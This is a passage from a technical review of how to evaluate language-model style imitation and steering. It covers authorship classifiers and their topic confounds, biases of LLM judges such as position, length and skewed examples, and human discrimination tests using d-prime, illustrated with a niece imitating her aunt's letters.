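| No author information (floor) | 31.0% | 63 | 0% | 97.9% | 22.9% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 57 | −13% | 91.5% | 18.3% |
| Hand-built steering vector | 34.5% | 70 | 16% | 94.3% | 26.2% |
| Steering vector predicted by a network | 35.0% | 71 | 18% | 89.6% | 28.4% |
| Small weight changes predicted by a network | 36.5% | 74 | 24% | 91.3% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning, with three abstracts in the prompt | 49.8% | 101 | 84% | 38.1% | 37.5% |
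| Genuine abstracts (ceiling) | 53.2% | 108 | 100% | n/a | 41.5% |

Fine-tuning came closest to the ceiling but produced the worst text. It won only 38.1% of the quality comparisons, and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetitions in its output. The judge tends to favour machine prose over human prose, so the high percentages elsewhere in the column mean little on their own, but the drop from 97.9% to 38.1% is far too large for this bias to explain.

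Outputs generated with the three abstracts in the prompt scored below the floor, which is a reference point rather than a minimum. Popp and colleagues suspect that the instruction to imitate made the register more generic.

The hand-built steering vector, the method closest to the formula for $\mathbf{v}$ given earlier, gained 3.5 points, or seven abstracts (70 against 63). Both methods wrote about the same 203 papers, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many verdicts changed. If steering turned seven misses into hits and no hits into misses, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If it turned twenty misses into hits and thirteen hits into misses, chance would produce a gap of at least seven about 30% of the time.

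The second test set has 328 authors who were not in the training data for either the generators or the classifier. Hand-built steering again beat the floor, by 26.2% to 22.9%, or about eleven abstracts, and all six methods ranked in the same order as on the first set. So the effect is probably real, but it is small, closing only about a sixth of the gap on both sets.

### Equal scores from unrelated vectors

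The network that predicts steering vectors scored one abstract more than the hand-built method, but it had not learned to find the same vectors. At the three layers where Popp and colleagues compared them, the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged between −0.03 and −0.05, about what two unrelated directions would have in 2,560 dimensions. The hand-built vectors also put most of their length into a few dimensions, while the predicted ones spread it evenly. With the predicted vectors at the same three layers, accuracy was 34.0%, so the near-tie with the hand-built method's 34.5% does not depend on where in the model the vectors are added.

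Popp and colleagues conclude that there need not be a single style direction, and that comparing vectors cannot replace scoring outputs. That seems right, but the tie also raises a doubt about the score because, as they acknowledge, they ran no control for a general shift toward human-written prose.

Such a shift could raise accuracy without imitating any particular person. The abstracts stored for the lookup are all by people, and an unsteered abstract differs from all of them because it sounds machine-written. A vector that makes the output sound less machine-written would bring it closer to all the authors at once, and the lookup could then use subject matter to pick out the right one more reliably. Two unrelated vectors might both do this, since both were built or trained to move the model from its own abstracts toward human ones.

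The missing control, which is easy to run, is to steer on the same paper with a different author's vector and count how often the lookup still returns the real author. If other authors' vectors also raise the count from 63 to around 70, the gain isn't specific to the real author. The niece could run the same check by building a vector from a neighbour's letters and seeing whether it also moves the outputs toward her aunt's writing.

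In a related check, they had the fine-tuned model write up other people's papers in the target author's style and measured how often the lookup named the target author. It did so for 0.3% of the abstracts, no better than guessing. The test cannot show whether the model failed to carry the author's style over to a new subject or the lookup failed to recognise it there. If the lookup failed, the equivalent scorer for the letters would reject a perfect letter in the aunt's voice about a train journey.

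### Classifiers checked on human text, then used on model text

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, studied a similar question on a much larger scale, with 400 ordinary writers of news stories, emails, forum posts and blogs. One model summarised a genuine text, and other models wrote a new version from the summary, given either five other texts by the same person or none. Wang and colleagues scored the results with four tools: an attribution classifier with a fixed list of authors, a same-author verifier, a statistical profile of each author's word use and syntax, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text.

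They first ran all four on genuine held-out texts, which gives a ceiling for each measure. The attribution classifier put the right author among its top five guesses for 80% to 95% of texts, depending on the collection. The verifier correctly judged 88% to 91% of pairs, and the profile matched the right author for 69% to 82% of texts. GPTZero labelled at least 99% of the texts human.

Their results are easier to read with the floor and ceiling next to them. These are the top-five attribution figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators in the study:

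| Collection | Chance | Floor: summary only | Five examples | Ceiling: genuine texts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 62% |
| Emails | 3% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 5% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 23% |
| Blogs | 5% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 33% |

The model closed about the same share of the gap for journalists as for people writing emails. Its raw scores were far better for journalists, but journalists tend to cover one subject, so a summary of the story is nearly enough to identify the author. Forum posts and blogs were harder to imitate by both measures.

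The verifier's results are harder to interpret. It passed 93% to 94% of the news stories that models wrote from a summary without examples, about 85% of such emails, and only 8% to 10% of such blogs. Wang and colleagues paired each output with the text its summary came from, so the two always had the same content, unlike genuine pairs of different texts by one author. Since at least 93% of news stories passed without examples, a 97% pass rate with examples is weak evidence of imitation. It is unclear why shared content helped so little with blogs. Perhaps blogs are so informal that the verifier rejected machine prose whatever its content.

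The verifier's pass rate for genuine same-author pairs is also missing. The reported accuracy, 89.2% for news, combines same-author pairs, which made up 40% of the test, with different-author pairs. The pass rate for news could therefore be anywhere from 73%, if every mistake was on a same-author pair, to 100%, if none was. An evaluator who reports verification should give this rate separately, because steered outputs have to match it.

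In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues chose the five examples to be on the same topic as the text to be written. Attribution got worse, with top-five attribution in emails falling from 69% to 36% on average across three models. They suggest that examples from a narrow cluster of topics show less of the author's range, which would fit the earlier point that varied examples narrow down a target faster than additional similar ones.

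### The move from human text to machine text

Apart from GPTZero, all of these classifiers were trained only on human writing, but the evaluator applies them to machine writing. Accuracy on genuine held-out texts measures how often the classifier identifies the right person when one of the listed people wrote the text. None of them wrote the steered output, yet the classifier still has to pick one, and its choice can depend on features that never varied among the human texts.

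There is direct evidence that machine text lies in a different region from human text. In Gupta and Ishihara's embedding, reviews by GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were on average 0.45 to 0.49 away from the reviewer they were meant to imitate, which is further than the 0.37 between two unrelated human reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classifier to tell apart seven sources, six models and the humans. It was right about 87% of the time and correctly identified over 95% of the human reviews.

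The scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues disagree. When GPT-4o was given five examples, its news stories passed the same-author verifier 95% of the time, but GPTZero classified only 0.08% of them as human. Wang and colleagues point out that GPTZero may be tuned to OpenAI's models, since it classified 20% of Gemini's news stories as human. Even so, passing a verifier trained only on pairs of human texts doesn't mean that a text would pass as human.

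An evaluator can add the unsteered model's own texts to the classifier as one more author, so that machine prose has its own class. The flat letter in the earlier example would then be classified as machine text rather than as the aunt's. However, the classifier may assign every output to the machine class, including letters the niece would accept, because of small regularities she would never notice. The score would then mostly measure whether a text is human. It is safer to report scores both with and without the machine class, since a steering method that gains only without it has probably changed the text without bringing it closer to the target.

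Several classifiers are also better than one. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* averages over an ensemble to reduce the bias of any single evaluator. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the classifiers share, though, and classifiers trained on the same exemplars are likely to share biases. A steering method tuned against a classifier can also exploit that classifier's weaknesses.

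### When the classifier learns the topic

The most common shared bias is topic. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured it with English translations of the Bible, where the same passage exists in several styles. They trained classifiers to tell two translations apart and controlled how many passages appeared in both. Their measure of overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

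where $S$ is the translation, $C$ is the passage, $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once you know the passage. At an overlap of 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so knowing the passage gives away the answer. At 1, both translations cover the same passages, and only the style can help.

A classifier trained at an overlap of 0 correctly classified 94.9% of held-out texts with the same arrangement, but only 55.3% of texts where the passage gave no clue (chance is 50%). A classifier trained at an overlap of 1 scored between 86% and 89% on every arrangement. Choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy would have selected the classifier that had learned almost no style. Testing on held-out texts can reveal that a classifier has memorised its training texts, but not that it relies on a confound,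 because the held-out texts share the training texts' confounds.

The experiment covers only one type of classifier and unusually neat text, since few people have the same letter in two people's words. But it gives the niece another reason to fill the other pile with the neighbours' garden letters, which raise the overlap.

Style embeddings have the same problem and a similar remedy. Training usually pulls texts by one author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes the flaw: if the different-author texts come from unrelated discussions, the model can separate them by topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, changed the pairs. Each training example has three texts: an anchor $a$, another text $p$ by the same author, and a text $n$ by a different author taken from the same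 conversation as the anchor. Training reduces a loss of the form

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the same-author text is closer to the anchor than the other person's by at least $m$. Because the other person was talking about the same thing, topic is no help in getting there. Embeddings trained this way represented style more independently of content than embeddings trained with looser control or none. A later embedding, StyleDistance, uses artificial pairs in which a language model has varied one style feature and kept the meaning nearly fixed.

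This remedy is only partial. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. In one test, the embedding must match texts by style while a distractor matches by topic. StyleDistance got 44% right and the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues got 32%. STAR, which Popp and colleagues used to predict their vectors, got 14%. Two versions of LUAR, including the one Gupta and Ishihara used for their threshold, got about 11%. StyleDistance was trained on two of the test's eleven datasets, and without them its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' embedding shrinks to about two percentage points.

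Rivera Soto and colleagues also report how well each embedding distinguishes same-author pairs from different-author pairs, on a scale where 50 is guessing. The LUAR version that Gupta and Ishihara used scored 86.8 when topic could help and 61.1 when it could not. The embedding by Wegmann and colleagues did best when topic could not help, scoring 65.6. That is better than guessing, but most people would probably consider it too weak for judging a single letter.

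Other proposals go further. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), for example, trains separate encoders for style and content. It isn't clear that the two can be cleanly separated. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls the question open and cites earlier work in which many style features that should have been neutral varied with topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which models 40,000 authors, found that performance fell on online communities held out from training, even with an embedding designed to represent style across genres.

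Removing topic also assumes that topic isn't part of the target. An embedding that ignores gardens is the right tool, though an imperfect one, for a niece who wants her aunt's voice. But if she wants more letters about gardens, the embedding will score a letter about a train journey as highly as one about roses, and a cruder classifier that learned both the garden and the voice would work better.

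## Language-model judges shown examples instead of a rubric

The niece could also skip training. She could paste some of her aunt's letters into a prompt, add a steered letter, and ask a strong language model whether her aunt might have written it. The model has already been trained on an enormous amount of prose, so she doesn't need to collect other people's letters first. But she can't inspect which similarities its answers depend on, and those answers can change with the wording and layout of her question.

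### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the judge a yes-or-no question. *PersonalBench* does this for blog posts, asking whether one person could have written both texts. The judge isn't told how similar the texts must be for a yes. Gupta and Ishihara could compute a cut-off from thousands of genuine reviews, but a judge model applies its own, which may be much too strict or too lax.

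A judge that sees the exemplars and two candidate outputs, then picks the closer one, doesn't need a cut-off. This works well for comparing two steering strengths, but one candidate wins even when both are terrible. The evaluator also has to define "closer". In *Writing Like the Best*, Liu and Chang (2025) gave models a text about one topic, such as an administrative district, and asked for a matching text about another. Their judge scored imitation of the exemplar separately from adaptation to the new topic, because a text that imitates too closely repeats facts that are false of the new topic. They report that the judge's verdicts aligned well with human ones.

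An evaluator can also hide a genuine text among the candidates and ask the judge to find it. If the judge can't, the steering has worked well, provided the judge would have noticed a poor imitation. Whether it notices can depend on which model wrote the imitation. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave GPT-4o 600 passages of 500 words from six kinds of writing, each with two continuations in random order, the author's own and a model's. GPT-4o found the author's continuation 85% of the time when Llama had written the other one, and 68% of the time when GPT-4o had.

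GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely around the overall 68%. It was right 96% of the time in fiction but only 33% of the time in transcripts of speech, where it picked the version GPT-4o had written twice as often as the real one. A style embedding got all 100 of the same transcripts right, perhaps because of formatting quirks in transcribed speech.

In the remaining format, the judge reads the exemplars and writes its own rubric, so the target is again described in words. *PersonalBench* produces its five style questions this way, from ten posts by each author. The niece could read the questions and remove a silly one, which she couldn't do if the judge only answered "yes". But anything about her aunt's writing that the questions leave out doesn't affect the score.

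The rubric questions in *PersonalBench* lost much of what distinguishes one author from another. The real authors' held-out posts had 42.7% of the traits on average, and posts by other bloggers had 39.0%. The rubric was also unstable. When the judge wrote the five traits three times for each of ten authors, the average overlap between two lists for the same author was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two lists of five that share two traits would score 0.25.

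A judge that writes its own rubric usually bases it on the request. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the baseline judge writes four to seven checkable questions from the user's prompt alone. A prompt like "Write more like these" would give such a judge almost nothing to work with. A rubric's wording can also partly determine the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes checking for this by training a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the rubric text alone. If the classifier succeeds, some questions get a yes almost regardless of the output.

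### The three-text test

The most thorough test of judges that are shown examples of a style is by Jangra and colleagues (posted August 2025, since revised). Each of its 636 items has a reference text and two candidates, and the scorer must pick the candidate closer in style to the reference. The items come from food reviews, scientific abstracts, blogs, work emails, song lyrics, Reddit posts, news reports and short stories.

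The candidates come in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest setting, one candidate is by the same author as the reference and the other is by a different author in a different kind of writing, so the choice might be between a blog post and a news report. In the middle setting, both candidates are the same kind of writing and only the author differs. In the hardest setting, GPT-4o wrote both candidates for the same request, which a model had reconstructed from the reference text. GPT-4o was given another text by the reference's author as a style sample for only one of them, and that candidate is supposed to be the right answer.

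These are the accuracies of some of the scorers. Guessing gives 50%, and the margins of error in the last column are a little under four points either way.

| Scorer | Other author, other kind of writing | Other author, same kind of writing | Model text, with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini as judge | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 69.3% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
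| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance embedding | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Majority vote of five metrics, no judge | 91.4% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

BLEU is an old metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share, and it takes very little compute. GPT-4.1 clearly beat it in the first two settings. In the third, the closest to steering, GPT-4.1 led by 4.7 points, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The majority vote, which combines BLEU, two similar overlap metrics and two style embeddings, scored as well as GPT-4.1 there. GPT-4.1 is an old model now, and a current one would probably do better.

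The 96.1% is weak evidence of sensitivity to style, because a scorer could often choose correctly in the first setting just by picking the candidate closer in length to the reference. Among the Reddit items, the same author's text averaged 38 words and the other candidate 410. Among the short stories, the averages were 1,289 and 267. Jangra and colleagues treat this setting as a sanity check that any usable metric has to pass.

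Llama's 15.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing because of the answer format. The prompt allowed four replies, "A", "B", "Both" and "None", and the last two, which small models often chose, counted as wrong. When Jangra and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B", Llama's average accuracy over the three settings, on 572 of the items, rose from 37.9% to 51.0%. The new format stopped the model from abstaining, and it then guessed. Automatic prompt tuning didn't raise its accuracy meaningfully above guessing either.

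### Having the sample and hitting the style

In the first two settings, the label is true because it is based on who wrote the text. In the third, the label records only that GPT-4o had a style sample in its prompt. Jangra and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text may not capture the author's style, and when they read the outputs they found that many lacked the authors' ellipses, odd capitalisation and slang. A judge that notices this and correctly prefers the other candidate is marked wrong.

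A small calculation shows how badly this muddles the score. Let $p$ be the share of items in which the sample really did bring the text closer to the author, and let $a$ be how often the judge picks whichever candidate is truly closer. Ignoring ties, the measured accuracy is

$$m = p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)$$

The 67.8% score alone doesn't show how accurate the judge is or how often the sample helped. A perfect judge would get that score if the sample helped in 67.8% of cases, and a judge that is right 67.8% of the time would get it if the sample always helped. If GPT-4.1 were as accurate here as it was on human authors, with $a$ at 80.7%, the sample would have helped in about 79% of cases.

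Other evidence suggests that samples often fail to help. Popp and colleagues, for example, got lower style accuracy with three of an author's abstracts in the prompt than with none. Testing a judge by whether it prefers steered letters to unsteered ones has the same problem, because a good judge will look bad if the steering failed.

Human readers also struggled with this setting. Jangra and colleagues showed three annotators 396 of the model-written pairs, along with the request and a text by the author. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on which output covered the requested content better, 64% on which was closer in style, and 40% on which they would use when writing their own reply. A month later, the same people repeated the exercise on 129 pairs, and the three figures were slightly lower, in the same order.

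Most of the 64% agreement on style is probably agreement that there was little to choose between the texts. The annotators' most common answer was "both", and they made a definite choice between the candidates on only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 pairs. Two people who each answered "both" at random 80% of the time, and spread the rest of their answers evenly over the four other options, would agree on 65% of the pairs without reading them.

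When the annotators did choose, the automatic scorers barely agreed with them. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 reached 0.08 and the best scorer, another word-overlap metric, reached 0.10. This makes it plausible that the style sample often changed little, and that the generator is responsible for a good part of the 67.8%. It doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 is useless, because the annotators made few definite choices and found long texts tiring to compare.

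### What else moves the verdict

A judge that compares two texts may favour one because of its position in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judges strayed from picking the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Reasoning and frontier models generally did better. The direction of this bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders, and the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 cases, with a much weaker preference for one position.

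The usual check is to swap the candidates and ask again. A judge that ignores the texts and picks the first slot with probability $q$ will name different winners in the two orders with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

When two outputs swap slots, a judge that picks at random changes its winner 50% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the judge relies more on the slot. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge, which is consistent with picking the first slot about 88% of the time regardless of content. The rates for Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below 50%, so swapping can't show whether slot preference or random choices made them inconsistent.

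*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, when the verdict flips, calling it a tie or asking a person. This removes the effect of answer order on the average, but the ties can make a real preference look smaller. In *Who Judges Matters*, a judge's preference for certain model families was about three times as large among pairs with consistent verdicts as in the headline figure. A comparison of two steering methods should therefore report the share of ties, since a high share can hide a real difference.

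Length is harder to handle because it may be part of the target. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that length affected judges' ratings of how relevant a passage was to a search query, even when the meaning stayed the same. The standard remedies in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* are to tell the judge to penalise padding or to cut the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. But cutting a letter removes its ending, and the way someone signs off is quite distinctive. Generating steered letters about as long as the genuine ones is better, unless the niece cares about length.

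Judges also give credit for copied wording. The judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* responded strongly to passages that repeated the query's exact words. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which studies judges of summaries at different levels of word overlap with human-written ones, concludes that such judging needs more than a simple comparison. *PersonalBench* measures this effect directly for style. Ordinary model output, written with no other information about the author, passed the same-author question 50% of the time when the writing request contained the first sentence of the author's real post, and 22% of the time when a neutral summary replaced that sentence.

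The leaked sentences even reversed a comparison between methods. With them, output from a model shown five of the author's posts scored 8 points lower than ordinary output on the judge's style questions. With neutral summaries, it scored about 5 points higher. The niece should therefore check whether her requests contain her aunt's own phrases before she scores anything.

### When the judge's examples carry verdicts

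People often give a judge a few worked examples, each showing an output and its correct verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples matters. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about short videos by comparing them with a correct answer. The experiment used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people also labelled the answers, and an automatic third vote settled their disagreements.

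When one or two of the four examples were labeled yes, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When three were labeled yes, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on the first dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% on the second, where people accepted 63.5%. On the first dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Having three examples labeled no didn't make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward yes, and that examples labeled mostly yes strengthen that bias.

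This evidence is narrow, since it comes from one small judge and doesn't concern style. There was also only one yes-heavy set of examples, and it had a different mix of question types. The warning still applies to exemplar-based judging, because an exemplar set contains only hits. The effect may not arise if the niece shows the letters simply as samples of her aunt's writing, because they then carry no verdict. But if she presents them as "letters that should pass", every example is a yes, which is a more extreme skew than the one Ahmad and colleagues tried. She could add some of the neighbours' letters as examples that should fail.

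The choice of examples adds noise even when the mix is balanced. When Ahmad and colleagues put a single worked example in the prompt, the measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% across five different examples. Part of that variation comes from the model that wrote the answers, because it also saw the examples. They recommend averaging over at least four draws. They point out that balanced examples remove only the inflation, and the judge's agreement with people on individual answers was still only fair.

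### The rubric the judge brings along

A judge shown examples can still be given a rubric. Jangra and colleagues told theirs to consider tone, vocabulary, pronouns, quotation style and dialect. The prompt in *PersonalBench* has a similar list and an instruction to ignore topic. The twenty letters alone leave open whether the garden is part of the target, but that instruction would exclude it.

The judge also applies weights that nobody has stated. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examined the reasons evaluators gave for their judgments of literary style. Word choice or sound came up in at least one of the two reasons for 93% of pairs, while voice and naturalness came up in 40% to 44%. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts. But if judges do rely this heavily on vocabulary, a steered letter full of the aunt's favorite words could pass even if its rhythm is one she would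 never have used.

### What happens without the reference

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how much examples contribute to a judge's accuracy. They had 36 people with writing backgrounds score model-written texts, and checked how often a GPT-5.2 judge agreed with them about which of two texts was better. The judge normally had a scoring rubric, a list of traits to look for, and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. The researchers removed one of these at a time. The table shows agreement with the human scores, where guessing would give 50%.

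| Task | Everything | Without rubric | Without traits | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Write from a short instruction | 92% | 72% | 76% | 56% |

Removing the reference hurt the judge's performance most in every task. The drop was largest, 36 points, when the writer had only a short instruction, and it left the judge barely better than chance. This makes sense because a short instruction gives little information about what a good text would look like, and the reference supplies the rest.

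The result is encouraging for the niece but doesn't transfer directly. The references in *RAVEL* were model answers to the same request as the judged text, and people scored general quality. Her letters are examples of a style, and they answer other requests. In the hardest setting tested by Jangra and colleagues, the judges had the author's real text for the same request, and GPT-4.1 still reached only 67.8%, so a reference helps more with some questions than with others. The rubric in *RAVEL* also added 10 to 20 points when the reference was present. If the niece can describe any part of what she wants, she should probably give the judge that description along with the letters.

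### Trying the judge on known letters

Before the niece trusts a judge on steered letters, she can run it on letters whose right answer she knows. Some should pass, and some should be near enough to fool a careless judge. If she wants her aunt's voice whatever the subject, useful test letters include these:

| Test letter | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out garden letter by her aunt | yes | The judge is too strict |
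| Her aunt's letter about a train journey | yes | The judge relies on the subject |
| A neighbour's short garden letter from the same years | no | The judge relies on subject, length or period |
| An unsteered model's letter for the same request | no | The judge accepts generic polished prose |
| A letter steered toward the neighbour | no | The judge rewards any human-sounding change |

As with a same-author verifier, she should count passes separately for each row, because a judge can reject half of her aunt's letters and still have high overall accuracy.

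The judge in *PersonalBench* answered yes for only 30% of pairs of posts by the same author, and for 7% of pairs by different people. It also answered yes for 22% of ordinary model posts written with no knowledge of the author, about three times the rate for another human's posts. One possible reason is that each generated post was on the same subject as the author's post it was compared with.

The best steering-like method there, which prompts the model with the author's posts alongside contrasting ones, got 36%. That is far below the hoped-for 100% but above the 30% for genuine posts. With 22% as the floor and 30% as the ceiling, the method would have closed 175% of the gap. This range is too narrow to measure how well a method works, particularly when the 36% has a margin of error of 8 points.

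Showing the judge more examples per question may lengthen the scale. In the same study, a style embedding distinguished same-author blog posts from different-author ones 76% of the time when comparing single posts and 96% when comparing groups of five. A judge model may similarly do better with five letters than with one, and the niece can check this by running the test letters both ways.

She will also need more test letters than she has. If she holds back five and the judge accepts all of them, that is only weak evidence that it works, because a judge that accepts just 55% of her aunt's letters would accept all five about one time in twenty. To get around this, she could test the same prompt on other people who left hundreds of letters or posts, using their neighbours as the impostors. That would give a firm estimate of how well the judge does with people in general, and the five letters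 could then at least reveal a judge that fails badly on her aunt. If she rewords the prompt until all five pass, they no longer test the judge, and she needs new letters for the final check.

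## Human forced-choice and discrimination tests

The niece could also ask people to judge the letters. A reader who has spent half an hour with the twenty letters needs no training data or prompt, and is more like the eventual audience for the steered letters than any embedding is. But readers get tired and disagree with one another, and a small change in the question can change what their answers measure.

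### Three questions that look alike

An experimenter can ask judges which of two texts is closer to the examples, which of two texts is genuine, or which of three texts is the odd one out. The results are all percentages, so it is easy to report the answer to one question as if it answered another.

In a forced-choice test, readers see some of the aunt's letters and pick which of two candidates sounds more like her. Neither candidate has to be genuine, so the answers show only which one readers find closer to her. As with a judge model, the winner may still be a poor imitation.

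When readers have to say which of two letters the writer really wrote, there is a right answer, and the steering has succeeded if they choose it about half the time. A rate far below 50% shouldn't count as a greater success, because it means readers found the imitation more convincing than the real letter, perhaps because the model exaggerated the writer's habits.

A reader can pick out the steered letter as the odd one out without knowing anything about the aunt, for example because it is longer or mentions a website. The experimenter then learns that the letters differ, but not whether the difference matters to the niece.

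Experimenters have standard formats for such questions. In a two-alternative forced choice, the reader sees two texts and must pick one, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In an ABX test, the reader sees text A from one source and text B from another, then says which of them a third text, X, goes with. Guessing is again right 50% of the time. In a triangle test, the reader sees three texts, two from one source and one from the other, and picks the odd one, so guessing is right 33.3% of the time. The experimenter randomises the order of the three texts, which has six possible arrangements (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB or ABB). The triangle test comes from the drinks trade, where tasters first used it on whiskeys and beers, according to *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*.

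A food tester can pour the same beer into two glasses, but two copies of one letter would give the answer away. The niece would have to use two different letters by her aunt and one steered letter. Readers might then choose a genuine letter because it is the only one about a funeral. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that if samples differ in anything besides the feature under study, the test cannot show which difference people noticed. So she should match the three letters for subject and length.

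### From percent correct to d-prime

The formats also differ in difficulty, so 75% correct in one is not equivalent to 75% in another. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) describes how food scientists dealt with this by borrowing a measure from radar engineering. A radar system's ability to detect an aircraft depends on the strength of the echo relative to the random variation in the background noise.

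The same ratio works for letters. Each letter gives a reader some impression of how much it sounds like the aunt. Her letters vary, and so does the reader's attention, so the impressions of genuine letters spread out around one average and the impressions of steered letters around a lower one. The measure, called d-prime, is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{genuine}} - \mu_{\text{steered}}}{\sigma}$$

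This assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, $\sigma$. In a two-alternative forced choice, the reader picks the letter that makes the stronger impression. Both impressions are noisy, so the difference between them has a spread of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(P)$$

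where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point and $z$ reverses it, turning a share back into a point. For 75% correct, $z$ is 0.674, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a d-prime of about 0.95. Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest treating a d-prime of 1, which means 76% correct in this format, as a threshold. A d-prime of 2 means 92%.

Some readers favour whichever letter comes first. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of teaching notes, gives a version of the formula that allows for this:

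$$d' = \frac{z(H) - z(F)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $H$ is how often the reader answers "first" when the genuine letter comes first, and $F$ is how often the reader answers "first" when it comes second. A reader with an $H$ of 90% and an $F$ of 50% gets 70% of the answers right and has a d-prime of 0.91. A reader who also gets 70% right but doesn't favour either position has a d-prime of only 0.74. The niece should therefore record the order of each pair along with the answer.

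Strictness is a bigger problem when readers see one letter at a time and answer yes or no to "Did she write this?" Suppose one reader says yes to 69% of the genuine letters and 31% of the steered ones, while a more trusting reader says yes to 93% and 69%. With equal numbers of both kinds of letter, the first reader is right 69% of the time and the second 62%. Yet d-prime, which for this format is $z$ of the yes rate for genuine letters minus $z$ of the yes rate for steered ones, is about 1 for both readers, so they can tell the letters apart equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes. Asking whether two letters are by the same person has a similar weakness, because readers, like judge models, apply their own cut-offs. Wichchukit and O'Mahony point out that these vary between people and drift over time. A forced choice avoids most of the problem.

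The next table shows what a d-prime of 0.95 corresponds to in each format, and roughly how many answers are needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that readers do better than guessing. The ABX row assumes the reader matches X to whichever text seems nearer.

| Format | Guessing | Correct at a d-prime of 0.95 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice | 50% | 75% | 25 |
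| ABX | 50% | 58% | 270 |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 41% | 235 |

The same readers judging the same letters would appear to discriminate well in the forced choice and hardly at all in the other two formats. A triangle test with 40 readers that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that the letters are indistinguishable. The forced choice is more sensitive because readers know what to look for, and it is the better format whenever they have seen enough examples to know what the aunt sounds like.

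### Why 50 out of 100 is weak evidence

Suppose that 100 people each see one genuine and one steered letter, and that 50 of them pick the genuine one. This doesn't show that readers cannot tell the letters apart, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The true rate would be 60% if one reader in five always spotted the genuine letter and the other four guessed, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The niece would probably care about that fifth reader, because it might be a cousin.

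An average of 50% can also come from two groups of readers with opposite results. If half the readers are right 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is 50%, although nearly everyone sees a difference. Giving each reader several pairs would show this. But 100 answers from five readers are weaker evidence than 100 answers from 100 readers, so the analysis has to group answers by reader.

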